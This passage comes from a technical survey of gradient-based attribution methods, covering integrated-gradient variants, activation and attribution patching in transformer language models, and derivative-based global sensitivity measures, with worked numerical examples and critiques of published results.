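The threshold is harder to justify, because a single cut relies on the output staying level afterwards. If the output climbs to 1.5 before settling at 1, it first passes 0.9 on the way up, and Split IG discards a further rise of 0.6 and a fall of 0.5. The published definition also requires the output to rise overall. If it falls, the baseline already meets the condition for the cut, so nothing is left to integrate unless you reverse the inequality.

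Integrated Decision Gradients (IDG), the method proposed by Walker and colleagues, replaces the cut with a continuous weight, which is the output's own slope along the path:

IDGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ)·(df/dα) dα.

Gradients count heavily where the output rises quickly and hardly at all where it is flat. In the two-input case, the weight is 3.21 on the first stretch of the path and 0.14 on the second, and the attributions are 1.65 and 1.25.

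Because most of the weight falls on a short stretch of the path, evenly spaced steps can miss it. Walker and colleagues therefore make an extra pass first, evaluating the output at 50 evenly spaced points, and then place 50 gradient steps mostly where the output rose. In their example, 31 of the 50 steps fall in the first fifth of the path, and the resulting map looks as good as one from 600 evenly spaced steps.

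IDG outperformed IG, Split IG, Guided IG and a fourth method on 5,000 ImageNet photographs in all 12 comparisons, which covered three networks with three insertion tests and one deletion test each. On the deletion test, where lower is better, IDG scored 0.108 with ResNet101, compared with 0.148 for Split IG and 0.181 for IG.

The paper also states, incorrectly, that IDG satisfies completeness when the output never falls along the path. Summing the formula over all the features gives the integral of (df/dα)², not of df/dα. For the running example, 1 − exp(−5x) between 0 and 1, IDG gives 2.5, although the output rises by 0.993. The proof changes the variable of integration from the position on the path to the output value. This cancels the weight, but the remaining integral adds up slopes per unit of output instead of per unit of distance travelled, so it isn't a path integral.

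Squaring also affects the scale and sign of the scores. For the function 3x, IDG gives 9 instead of 3, and doubling a model's output quadruples its attributions. For −3x it also gives 9, so an input that lowered the output gets a positive score. IDG scores are therefore better read as a ranking, and only when the output mostly rises along the path.

### Routes that avoid the flat part

*Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) keeps both endpoints but changes the path between them. At each step, it moves only the pixels with the smallest slopes towards their final values, so a pixel with a large, possibly noisy slope isn't moved until its slope shrinks or no pixels with smaller slopes are left to move. Completeness still holds because the method integrates gradients along a path.

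Guided IG's path can be up to √N times as long as the straight line, where N is the number of inputs. As with IG, the number of gradients needed grows with the number of steps, but each step depends on the one before, so the software can't compute the steps for one image as a batch. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* reports that on ResNet101, Guided IG took 31.7 milliseconds per step and IG took 1.6.

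The rule can also misplace credit. For min(1, x₁ + 3x₂), the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) reaches the maximum output of 1 a quarter of the way along, and IG gives 0.25 to x₁ and 0.75 to x₂. Guided IG moves x₁ first because its slope is smaller. That alone brings the output to 1, so x₁ gets all the credit even though x₂ has three times the slope.

IG², introduced in the previous section, builds its baseline by moving the input step by step towards a contrasting example (the reference), and it integrates along the same path. Each step usually lowers the original class's score quickly, so little of the path lies on the plateau. A pixel's attribution is roughly the sum, over the steps, of the slope of the class score multiplied by the slope of the distance to the reference.

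Zhuo and Ge illustrate this with max(x₁, x₂ − 1) at (3, 3) and a reference of (0, 0). IG gives x₂ no credit because x₁ is larger than x₂ − 1 everywhere on the straight line between these points. IG²'s path ends at (0, 1) instead, and x₂ gets some credit. That credit comes from the route, since a straight line from (0, 1) would still give x₂ zero.

Each step takes two gradients, one to choose the direction and one to integrate, and the direction-finding steps must run one after another. The user must also choose a reference, a step size and a number of steps. Completeness holds only relative to the endpoint the search happens to reach, so two runs with different references account for different changes in the output.

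On ImageNet, IG² scored 0.656 on the insertion test, against 0.545 for Guided IG and 0.476 for IG. On the deletion test, where lower is better, IG² scored 0.115 and IG scored 0.205. Expected gradients, which uses straight lines from training images, scored 0.116, so avoiding the plateau can't explain the whole improvement over IG. IG² did worse than IG on infidelity, which measures how badly the attributions predict changes in the output when features change. On a synthetic benchmark, IG² and Guided IG both had an error of 0.021, while IG had 0.015.

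### Entropy-regularized integrated gradients

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) divides each step's change in output among the features, instead of multiplying slopes by distances. If gᵢ is the slope for feature i at a given step, that feature's share is

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ² / τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ² / τ),

and its attribution is the sum over all steps of wᵢ multiplied by the change in output. A flat stretch adds little because there is hardly any change to divide. The parameter τ, called the temperature, sets how evenly the shares are spread: the higher it is, the less the slopes matter.

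The shares at each step add up to 1, so the attributions satisfy completeness: they add up to the output difference whatever the number of steps. You can therefore no longer use the completeness gap to detect that you used too few steps. The method takes about 25% longer per step than IG. In the two-input case, with the recommended temperature of 3, it gives each input about 0.50.

The paper tested the method on six ImageNet networks, three of them vision transformers, using 200 steps and a black baseline. It compared the method with IG, Guided IG, BlurIG, SmoothGrad and Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI), which also divides each step's output change among the inputs, but in direct proportion to the squared slopes. The comparison did not include Split IG, IDG or IG².

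The new method did about as well as the next-best method on insertion and deletion tests, with an average lead of only 0.44%. Its maps matched hand-drawn object outlines about 28% better than those of the next-best method. The largest gain was in stability, which the paper measured by making 50 small random changes to each of 100 images. On average, the new method's maps changed about 55 times less than those of the next-best method. Results were similar on five other networks, which were trained to recognise pet breeds.

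The stability figure looks less impressive given the formula. When the squared slopes are far below τ, the shares are nearly equal, so the map changes little. Two of the three stability measures also record the absolute size of the change, which favours maps with small values. On ResNet101, the method beat the next best by a factor of about 116 on one of those measures, but by about 12 on the measure that divides by the map's own size. According to the paper itself, low noise doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation.

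Spreading credit evenly also breaks the dummy axiom. If a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, and both go from 0 to 1, a temperature of 3 gives 0.58 of the credit to x₁ and 0.42 to x₂. An unused pixel among 150,528 gets only a tiny share, but in a table with ten columns the misplaced credit would be a serious fault. The right temperature also depends on the units of the inputs and the output, because the method compares it with squared slopes.

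### Noise or opposing influences

A flat output can result from two strong influences that offset each other, and the slopes on the path don't show whether it does. The two-input example, for instance, fits two quite different models. This weakens the argument for discounting flat stretches, which is that slopes can't explain the output if they don't move it.

In the first model, each input has its own curve and the output is the sum of the curves. The curve for x₁ climbs by 0.45 and then by 1.49, while the curve for x₂ climbs by 0.45 and then falls by 1.39. In the second model, both curves climb by 0.45 and then by 0.05. Once the average of the inputs passes 0.28, the second model also adds a ripple, 0.01·sin(200(x₁ − x₂)). The ripple is zero on the path, where x₁ = x₂, but its slope there is +2 for x₁ and −2 for x₂.

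| Quantity (x₁, x₂) | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in output when that input alone goes to 0 | 1.94, −0.94 | 0.49, 0.51 |
| IG | 1.94, −0.94 | 1.94, −0.94 |
| Split IG, 90% threshold | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.45 |
| IDG | 1.65, 1.25 | 1.65, 1.25 |
| Entropy-regularized IG, τ = 3 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |

IG is exactly right for the first model, but the three remedies give x₂ a positive score even though removing it nearly doubles the output. For the second model, IG is badly wrong, while Split IG and entropy-regularized IG are close to correct. All four methods give the same scores for both models, because they use only the models' behavior on the straight line, where the models are identical. Guided IG leaves the line, so its scores can differ between the models. It must agree with IG on the first model, because the inputs don't interact there and the path doesn't affect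 the scores.

Real networks probably contain both kinds of cancellation. The gradient on Inception-v3's flat stretch was averaged over about 144 steps, so slopes that changed sign at random from step to step would mostly have averaged out. The slopes must have kept much the same direction, although the ripple shows that this can happen without any large influence. The 2016 camera photograph is probably a case of real opposing influence, since the network became more confident in its label once the misleadingly highlighted areas were black.

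An experiment in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* supports the same conclusion for a related kind of cancellation, in which one pixel's slope changes sign along the path. One version of the method multiplied each share by the sign of the slope, so that such a pixel's contributions tend to cancel. The maps overlapped more with the objects, but the deletion score got worse on all six networks, going from 0.327 to 0.700 on ResNet101. The paper's explanation is that the signed version can cancel out pixels the model does respond to.

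The published evidence for the remedies comes mainly from insertion and deletion tests. These tests use only the ranking of the pixels, so IDG's scores don't suffer when its attributions have the wrong total. The deletion results for Guided IG also conflict. With ResNet101, Walker and colleagues found it better than IG, at 0.155 against 0.181, while the entropy-regularization paper found it much worse, at 0.577 against 0.388. The two papers used different deletion procedures, so their scores aren't comparable, but the order of the methods shouldn't depend so heavily on the procedure.

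Miglani and colleagues suggest keeping IG but plotting the output and the gradient's size along the path, and comparing full IG with Split IG if the flat part contributes a lot. If the two methods score a group of features differently, you can set that group to its baseline values and measure the change in output. If the output rises, as the negative scores from full IG imply, the opposing influence is real and Split IG has left it out. If the output barely moves or falls, the flat stretch has probably distorted the full IG result.

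## Estimating the effect of parts inside a language model

The features in earlier sections were inputs, such as pixels or words. Researchers who study how language models work apply the same arithmetic to a model's internal parts to find out which of them produced an answer. Gradients are just as local there, and several studies have measured the error in the resulting estimates.

Most language models are transformers, which process a prompt in layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of neurons that works on each token separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to the residual stream, each token's running vector, which later layers take as input. An activation is the value of any of these parts for a given prompt.

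### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces one activation with its value from another prompt and measures the change in output. A common test case is indirect object identification (IOI), which uses prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) should continue with "Mary". The metric M is often the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with a third name, which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely.

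To test one attention head, you run the corrupted prompt and save the head's output a′. You then run the original (clean) prompt twice, once normally and once with the head's output a replaced by a′. The difference in M between these two runs is the head's effect. The corrupted prompt is the baseline, so a head that produces the same output on both prompts has a measured effect of zero, even if the model relies on it heavily.

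These effects are not shares of a total. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) reports that patching two word positions in one layer of the model Pythia-410M moved the output about 20% further than replacing the entire prompt did. The patched run mixed states from two prompts, so the rest of the model responded to a combination that neither prompt produces.

Each patch requires a separate run of the model. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges (connections between parts) in GPT-2 small. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

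### Attribution patching

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, replaces all these runs with a linear estimate:

M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a)·∇M(a).

A single backward pass on the clean run gives the gradient for every activation. With one forward pass on each prompt, that makes three passes in total, however many parts the model has. The estimate is again gradient × change, with the clean activation as the input and the corrupted activation as the baseline, but the sign is reversed because patching moves from the input to the baseline. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that several methods of this kind need the corrupted prompt to line up with the clean one, so that each activation has a counterpart.

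The estimate can fail badly for attention. An attention head scores each earlier token by comparing that token's key vector with the current token's query vector. Softmax then turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. With two keys, the weight on the first is 1/(1 + exp(−g)), where g is the first score minus the second.

At g = 6, the attention weight is 0.9975. If patching a key reduces the gap g to 0, the weight falls to 0.5, a change of −0.4975. The slope at g = 6 is 0.00247, so multiplying it by the change in g, −6, gives an estimate of −0.0148, about 34 times too small.

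Patching in the opposite direction overestimates the effect. At g = 0 the slope is 0.25, so the linear estimate is that raising the gap to 6 adds 1.5 to the weight. The true increase is 0.4975, and a weight can't exceed 1. Attribution patching therefore either misses this key or exaggerates its effect, depending on which prompt is treated as clean.

### Recomputing the softmax

Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching to rank all the parts by estimated effect, then check the top of the list with activation patching. A part ranked too low may never get checked, while ranking one too high wastes only one run, so they looked for false negatives and found two kinds.

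Saturated attention, as in the example, is one. Their remedy is to recompute the softmax with the patched key or query, and to use the gradient only for what comes after:

estimate = (patched weights − clean weights)·∇M(weights).

In the example, recomputing the softmax gives the true change in the attention weight, −0.4975. Multiplying this change by the gradient for the weight leaves only the error from the rest of the network. An efficient implementation can recompute the weights for all keys and queries with less computation than two forward passes. On Pythia-12B, many of the missed parts were keys and queries whose patches changed the attention weights a lot, and recomputing the softmax brought most of the improvement.

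The other kind of false negative comes from cancellation. Suppose a part raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, so its true effect is 0.10. If the gradient-based estimate of the indirect effect is −0.99, an error of 10%, the estimated total is 0.01. GradDrop addresses this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. When the layer that carries the indirect effect is blocked, the estimate is the direct effect of 1.00. GradDrop needs one extra backward pass per layer.

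The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Kramár and colleagues report the ratio of direct to total effect for the three missed parts that GradDrop corrected most: 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The first two ratios fit the explanation, since a direct effect several times the total means that something offset most of it. The third part had no direct effect, so GradDrop must have helped there for another reason.

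The full method, AtP\*, combines both remedies. Kramár and colleagues also suggest patching random groups of the low-ranked parts, which gives a statistical limit on the size of any effect the screen missed.

### Overestimates

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) found errors in the other direction. They applied attribution patching to edges, a method they call edge attribution patching (EAP), and compared its scores with those from activation patching on a small model that completes Python documentation. The scores agreed poorly, with an R² of 0.27.

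The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, from which they conclude that EAP roughly doubles the apparent size of effects. The slope alone doesn't show this. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, so the true effects and the estimates were spread out about equally. A correlation that weak gives a slope near one half even when the estimates are no larger than the true effects overall.

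The better evidence is a plot of M as one edge's activation moves gradually from its clean to its corrupted value. The curve rises steeply at first and then levels off, so the tangent at the clean end overestimates the total change in M. The other outlying edges behaved the same way.

EAP nevertheless recovered known circuits better than ACDC, a slower method based on activation patching, on two of three tasks. A circuit is a small set of edges that carries out a task. Finding one mainly requires ranking the right edges near the top, which rough estimates can do. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges that remain.

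### Averaging gradients between the two prompts

Hanna and colleagues respond to flat slopes as integrated gradients (IG) does, by averaging. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the embeddings e′ of the corrupted prompt with the embeddings e of the clean one, and averages the gradient over m blends:

score = (a′ − a)·(1/m)·Σₖ ∇M(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)), for k = 1, …, m.

They use m = 5. Averaging also makes it possible to use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the patched and normal outputs as the metric. Plain attribution patching can't use this metric because the divergence is never negative and is zero when nothing has been patched, so the clean run is a minimum and every gradient there is zero. Averaging avoids this problem because the gradients at the blended inputs are not zero.

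EAP-IG changes the whole prompt together, so its estimates can differ from what activation patching measures. For example, if M = a₁·a₂ and both activations go from 1 to 0, patching a₁ alone changes M by −1. Plain attribution patching also gives exactly −1 for a₁. EAP-IG with many steps gives −0.5, because it splits the joint change equally between the two activations, as IG did with x₁·x₂.

This may explain why EAP-IG found better circuits than EAP on several GPT-2 small tasks even though its errors against activation patching were not consistently smaller. Hanna and colleagues judged circuits by faithfulness, which is how well the model still does the task when every edge outside the circuit carries its corrupted value. On a task that asks for the country of a given capital, EAP-IG's circuits scored at least 0.2 higher than EAP's at every size, on a scale where 1 is the full model's performance.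 On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges failed completely because EAP had scored the edge from the input to the first MLP too low. On IOI, both methods stayed at about 0.6, while circuits chosen by activation patching passed 0.8.

EAP-IG's scores correlated better with the true effects than EAP's did on all six tasks, with correlations above 0.8. But EAP's ranking of all the edges was closer to the true ranking, and EAP-IG's tended to agree better only on roughly the top 50. The averaging therefore helped with a small number of very important edges.

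Zhang and Wang (2026) write in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that a variance analysis by Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2026) found EAP-IG's circuits to be unstable when the prompts or the method's settings change.

### Apollo Research's case for a straight path

The AI safety organization Apollo Research defends using IG inside a model for a different reason. Its blog post *Interpretability* notes that a hidden layer has no natural set of axes. Turning the axes by 45 degrees, for example, changes the activation (1, 1) to (√2, 0). Apollo Research proposes that the first axis should then get all the credit, since the second coordinate is zero at both the baseline and the end. IG meets this requirement because its straight path from zero stays on the first axis. A curved path leaves that axis and can give credit to a direction in which nothing changed overall.

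The post presents this as proof that IG is the only method that satisfies its five axioms. The proof relies on Friedman's cost-sharing theorem, which Lundstrom and colleagues showed doesn't carry over to neural networks without a further axiom. The argument still gives a good reason to prefer the straight line over other paths on which no feature reverses direction. That reason doesn't apply to EAP-IG, because its path is straight only in the embeddings. In the hidden layers, the activations of the blended prompts generally follow a curve.

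Apollo Research says it has no principled way to choose the baseline. If every layer uses its average activation as the baseline, the attributions between one layer and the next won't add up, because feeding a layer its average input doesn't generally produce its average output.

One commenter rejects completeness as a requirement and sees no reason to care about slopes at the baseline. Another asks whether IG is slower than removing a feature. It is slower for a single pair of features. To score every pair between two layers with d features each, removal takes about d² forward passes, while IG takes about d backward passes for each step on the path.

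### Paths that avoid the flat part

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *EAP-GP* that EAP-IG's path still crosses flat regions. For one edge on the IOI task, the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path. EAP-GP therefore uses a curved path. At each step, it moves the activation in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output on the corrupted prompt.

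With 97.5% of GPT-2 small's edges removed, the circuits compared as follows:

| Method | Faithfulness on IOI | Faithfulness on Greater-Than | Time on IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 96.3% | 12.6 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 97.6% | 49.7 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 99.8% | 232.5 s |

In the Greater-Than task, the model must complete a year such as "17…" with a later year than one already mentioned. The gain on IOI is large, but the reasoning behind it is less convincing than the result. An average slope should include flat stretches, so they aren't errors in themselves. EAP-GP averages the gradient over the bent path but multiplies it by the straight-line difference a′ − a, so the result is no longer an integral along either path. In the two-key example, sampling only the steeper half, between g = 0 and g = 3, and multiplying by the full distance of 6 gives 0.905 instead of 0.498.

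Using more than five steps sometimes made the circuits worse, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because the path becomes unstable near its end. EAP-GP's scores are best treated as a ranking, like those of Integrated Decision Gradients in the previous section.

### Changing the backward pass

Two other methods still use a single backward pass but change its rules. RelP (2025), by Farnoush Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, replaces ordinary gradients with rules from relevance propagation, a family of methods that pass an output score back through the layers. GIM (2026), by Joakim Edin and colleagues, changes the rule for the softmax.

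Attention weights add up to 1, so lowering one token's score raises the weights on the other tokens. If two tokens carry the same information, lowering either score leaves the output unchanged. The gradient and a single patch therefore both miss the tokens' influence, as with the shared ceiling min(1, x₁ + x₂). GIM addresses this by removing the term for the redistribution of attention weights from the backward pass.

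Removing that term should help find circuits but may make predictions of single patches less accurate. Zhang and Wang's tests partly fit this. For the five most influential heads, GIM had larger errors than attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On GPT-2's IOI task, its error was 54.71%, compared with 18.07% for attribution patching. But in a smaller test on Pythia-410M, GIM's median error over all the heads was lower, at 2.6% compared with 4.4%. They left RelP out of their comparison because it works at a different level of detail.

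### Adding the curvature

Zhang and Wang keep the clean activation as the starting point and add the next term of the Taylor series. With δ = a′ − a, the error of attribution patching is

½·δᵀHδ + remainder,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the activation. If the curvature changes at a rate of at most L along the way, the remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6. A second backward pass gives the product Hδ without ever building the matrix, and on Pythia-410M the whole calculation took 2.8 times as long as attribution patching.

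The size of the curvature term relative to the first-order estimate gives a reliability score:

R = |½·δᵀHδ| / |∇M·δ|.

A value near 0 suggests the estimate is sound, and a value near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. Computing this value doesn't require activation patching.

When δ is large, a single correction can overshoot or fall short. The multi-step version divides the move from a to a′ into K equal steps, recomputes the gradient and curvature at the start of each step, and adds up the results. The upper bound on the error then shrinks as 1/K².

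Applied directly to the two-key example, where the gap closes from 6 to 0, the methods give these estimates:

| Calculation | Estimated change in weight |
|---|---|
| Slope at the clean end (attribution patching) | −0.015 |
| Slope and curvature at the clean end | −0.059 |
| One slope at the midpoint | −0.271 |
| Five slopes, spaced as in EAP-IG | −0.349 |
| Five steps with slope and curvature | −0.488 |
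| Five slopes, each in the middle of its step | −0.498 |
| True change | −0.498 |

The reliability score here is 3.0, a clear warning, but a single correction recovers only 12% of the effect because the curve's slope and curvature are both nearly zero at the clean end. A single gradient at the midpoint is much more accurate. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that it leaves only a third-order error, the same order as Zhang and Wang's correction, and it needs no second derivatives.

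### How well the correction works

Zhang and Wang measured the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Unlike EAP-IG, their IG baseline moves one head at a time, so in principle it converges to the exact effect of patching that head. Five correction steps take ten backward passes per head, as do ten IG steps.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | IG, ten steps |
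|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | not run |

In GPT-2, for example, the head L4H11 (layer 4, head 11) has a true effect of 0.765 on IOI, which ranks it 7th of 144. Attribution patching estimates the effect as 0.174 and ranks the head 27th, so a search for the top 20 would miss it. One correction step raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The reliability score was 1.32, far above the threshold of 0.3 that Zhang and Wang recommend.

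On Pythia-410M, using a single step more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to patches too large for a second-order expansion, and the error did fall with more steps.

They also claim to beat IG on this task with less than a third of the computation, comparing their five-step method (18.03%) with 35-step IG (18.47%). But their table also lists ten-step IG at 17.26%, which is better than both and takes the same computation as their five-step method. It is also better than a version of their method that uses more computation (17.57%). In the direct test at equal computation, they call the result a tie. Over nine tasks, that test gave seven ties and two wins for their method, both by less than half a percentage point.

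IG's error on one head should vanish as the number of steps grows, but in the IG column it rises slightly between 10 and 35 steps on Pythia-410M. A mismatch between the two calculations is a likely cause, as it is when a completeness gap won't close, but the paper doesn't explain the rise. Until the rise is explained, the large errors on the factual tasks, 32% to 64% at ten steps, are weak evidence about curvature.

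Zhang and Wang call IG infeasible for models with 8 billion parameters or more, where they say it takes about 25 GPU-days per task, and say their correction takes 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours. According to the paper's appendix, the correction is this fast because it computes Hδ for all the heads at once and then reads off each head's part. That part includes interactions with the changes in every other head, which the formula for a single patch leaves out. For M = a₁·a₂, attribution patching gives the correct effect for a₁, −1, but the shared calculation would change it to −0.5.

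The reliability score is a useful but coarse warning sign. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. On GPT-2's IOI task, correcting only the heads above a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the full improvement with 28% of the computation. The score would be much less useful in a network of ReLUs, where the curvature is zero everywhere except at the kinks.

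### Results on a shared benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB, 2025), by Aaron Mueller and colleagues, tests circuits of many sizes. Its CPR score adds up how much of the model's performance the circuits recover (higher is better), and its CMD score adds up how far the circuits' performance differs from the full model's (lower is better). Zhang and Wang report results for six settings, in which their method treats each edge separately instead of using the shared calculation.

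| Model and task | CPR: EAP | CPR: EAP-IG | CPR: five steps | CMD: EAP | CMD: EAP-IG | CMD: five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 1.19 | 1.83 | 2.24 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI | 0.27 | 1.64 | 1.76 | 0.041 | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.86 | 1.15 | 1.33 | 0.086 | 0.070 | 0.027 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 1.28 | 3.29 | 2.15 | 0.045 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
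| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 1.47 | 1.58 | 1.97 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.051 |
| Gemma-2-2B, science questions | 1.43 | 1.60 | 1.94 | 0.037 | 0.043 | 0.017 |

The five-step correction beats both other methods on both scores in five of the six settings. EAP-IG beats EAP on CPR in every setting, but on CMD only in the two smaller models. In Gemma-2-2B, plain EAP has the better CMD on all three tasks. A CPR above 1 means the circuits outperform the full model on average, which a method can achieve by leaving out edges that work against the answer. CMD therefore better suits someone trying to describe the model as it is.

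### The nearest nonlinearity or the rest of the network

Kramár et al. and GIM both modify the calculation at the softmax. This approach assumes that much of the error arises in a nonlinear step close to the patched part. Zhang and Wang argue that the error comes mainly from the rest of the network, so local corrections can't work. For neurons, they found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the local curvature produced errors of over 750%.

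That comparison isn't fair to local repairs. If a neuron turns its input z into a = f(z), the chain rule gives

d²M/dz² = M″(a)·f′(z)² + M′(a)·f″(z).

The neuron's own share of the curvature is M′(a)·f″(z), where M′(a) is the neuron's effect on the output. Zhang and Wang tested the local correction ½·f″(z)·δ², which leaves out M′(a). Since M′(a) differs from neuron to neuron, a poor match is unsurprising.

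Their appendix has better evidence, and it favors the nearest nonlinearity. Overwriting a neuron's input with z′ does exactly the same thing as overwriting its output with f(z′), so the true effect is the same. Attribution patching's median error was not:

| Model | Patching before the activation function | The same, with one correction step | Patching after the activation function |
|---|---|---|---|
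| Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 11.7% | 4.3% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 35.4% | 15.6% | 6.2% |

Patching after the activation function means computing that function exactly and using the gradient for everything else, as AtP\* does with the softmax. It takes no extra computation and leaves less than half as much error as the second-order correction. For these neurons, most of the error came from the activation function.

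The two sides mostly studied different parts of the model. Kramár and colleagues found their false negatives in keys and queries, which feed directly into a softmax. Zhang and Wang mainly studied the outputs of attention heads, which come after the softmax, so any error there must arise later in the model. On those outputs, one correction step cut the median error by 72% to 90% in the models they tested. A sensible procedure is to compute the nearest nonlinear step exactly, if there is one, and to use the second-order correction or a few averaged gradients for the rest.

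The evidence comes from fairly small models. Hanna and colleagues used GPT-2 small, and Zhang and colleagues also tested EAP-GP on larger versions of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. Zhang and Wang tested GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, up to 9 billion parameters. The false negatives that led to AtP\* came from Pythia-12B. Most of the corrupted prompts differed from the clean ones by a single word or token. When Zhang and Wang swapped whole landmark names, one correction step still cut the average error by 54% on GPT-2 and 59% on Pythia-410M.

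## Measuring a variable's influence over its whole range

Integrated gradients and activation patching explain one prediction at a time. An engineer can't use them to find out which of 40 sensors a model could do without, because a sensor that had no effect on one prediction may determine the next. That requires the slope of the model's output with respect to each sensor, measured at many inputs.

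### Look at the slopes before averaging them

The calculation has four steps:

1. Fix the distribution of inputs, either as the rows of a dataset or as a stated range for each variable.
2. Compute the gradient at every row, or at a large random sample of points from the ranges.
3. For each variable, plot the slopes as a histogram and against the variable's own value.
4. Choose an average that suits what the plots show.

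This lets the other inputs vary as they do in the data, whereas a sweep of one input holds them at one row's values.

The slope of the logistic function f(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−2x)) peaks at 0.5 at x = 0 and falls towards zero on both sides, so the average slope again depends heavily on the range.

| Uniform range of x | Mean of x | Slope at the mean | Average slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.166 |
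| −1 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.381 |
| 0 to 6 | 3 | 0.0049 | 0.083 |

The slope at the mean is three times the average slope in the first row and about a seventeenth of it in the last.

Econometricians have names for the last two columns. They often fit logistic curves to yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether someone has a job, and call a slope a marginal effect. The marginal effect at the mean is the slope for a person with average values of every variable, though such a person may not exist. The average marginal effect is the mean slope across everyone in the sample. It estimates how much the average predicted probability would change, per unit of x, if everyone's x rose slightly. For a variable coded 0 or 1, econometricians usually use the change in output when the variable goes from 0 to 1 instead of the slope.

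Even the average marginal effect may describe few of the people it averages over. With x between −3 and 3, the slopes run from 0.005 to 0.5, and half of them are below 0.09. An average can also hide opposite effects. If a drug raises a score by 1 per unit of dose in half the patients and lowers it by 1 in the other half, the mean slope is zero, but a histogram of the slopes has two spikes. Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) warn in *VARSHAP* that attributions based on the whole dataset can mislead about subgroups for this reason.

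NeuralSens, an R package for neural networks by Jaime Pizarroso and colleagues, plots the distribution of each variable's slopes and reports their mean, their standard deviation and a measure based on their squares. If the standard deviation is near zero, the slope hardly changes and the mean describes it well. If the mean is near zero but the standard deviation is large, the variable does affect the output, but its positive and negative slopes cancel in the mean.

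A wide spread of slopes can come from either a curved effect or an interaction with other variables. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, note the same ambiguity in the standard deviation used by the Morris method, an older technique that uses differences over large steps instead of derivatives. For example, take x₁²/2 and x₁·x₂, with both inputs independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The slopes for x₁ are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both functions, so their histograms are identical. Plotting the slopes against x₁ distinguishes the two, because the first function gives a straight line and the second gives a shapeless cloud.

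### Mean, absolute and squared slopes

The slope of (x − 0.5)² is 2x − 1. If x is uniform between 0 and 1, the slope runs from −1 to 1 and averages zero, even though the output depends on x. This average depends only on the outputs at the two ends of the range, which are equal here.

The mean absolute slope is 0.5 and the mean squared slope is 1/3. Positive and negative slopes can't cancel in either average, so both detect the dependence, but neither shows whether the variable raises or lowers the output.

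The mean absolute slope and the mean squared slope can also rank variables differently. Suppose variable A has a slope of 10 in 1% of the rows and zero elsewhere, while variable B has a slope of 0.5 everywhere. Their mean absolute slopes are 0.1 and 0.5, so B ranks higher. Their mean squared slopes are 1 and 0.25, so A ranks higher. Squaring suits someone concerned about rare but large responses, while the absolute value better describes the typical row.

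Averages of this kind are called derivative-based global sensitivity measures (DGSM). The most widely used is the mean squared slope,

νᵢ = E[(∂f/∂xᵢ)²],

where E is the average over the input distribution. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* cites these measures as its reason for weighting features by their squared slopes. The mean squared slope is also popular because it limits a second kind of importance measure, one based on variance.

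### How squared slopes limit Sobol' indices

For independent inputs, Sobol' indices divide up the variance of the output. The first-order index Sᵢ is the share of the variance that you would expect to remove by learning the value of xᵢ alone. The total index Sᵢᵗᵒᵗ is the share you would expect to remain if you knew every input except xᵢ, so it also counts the interactions that involve xᵢ.

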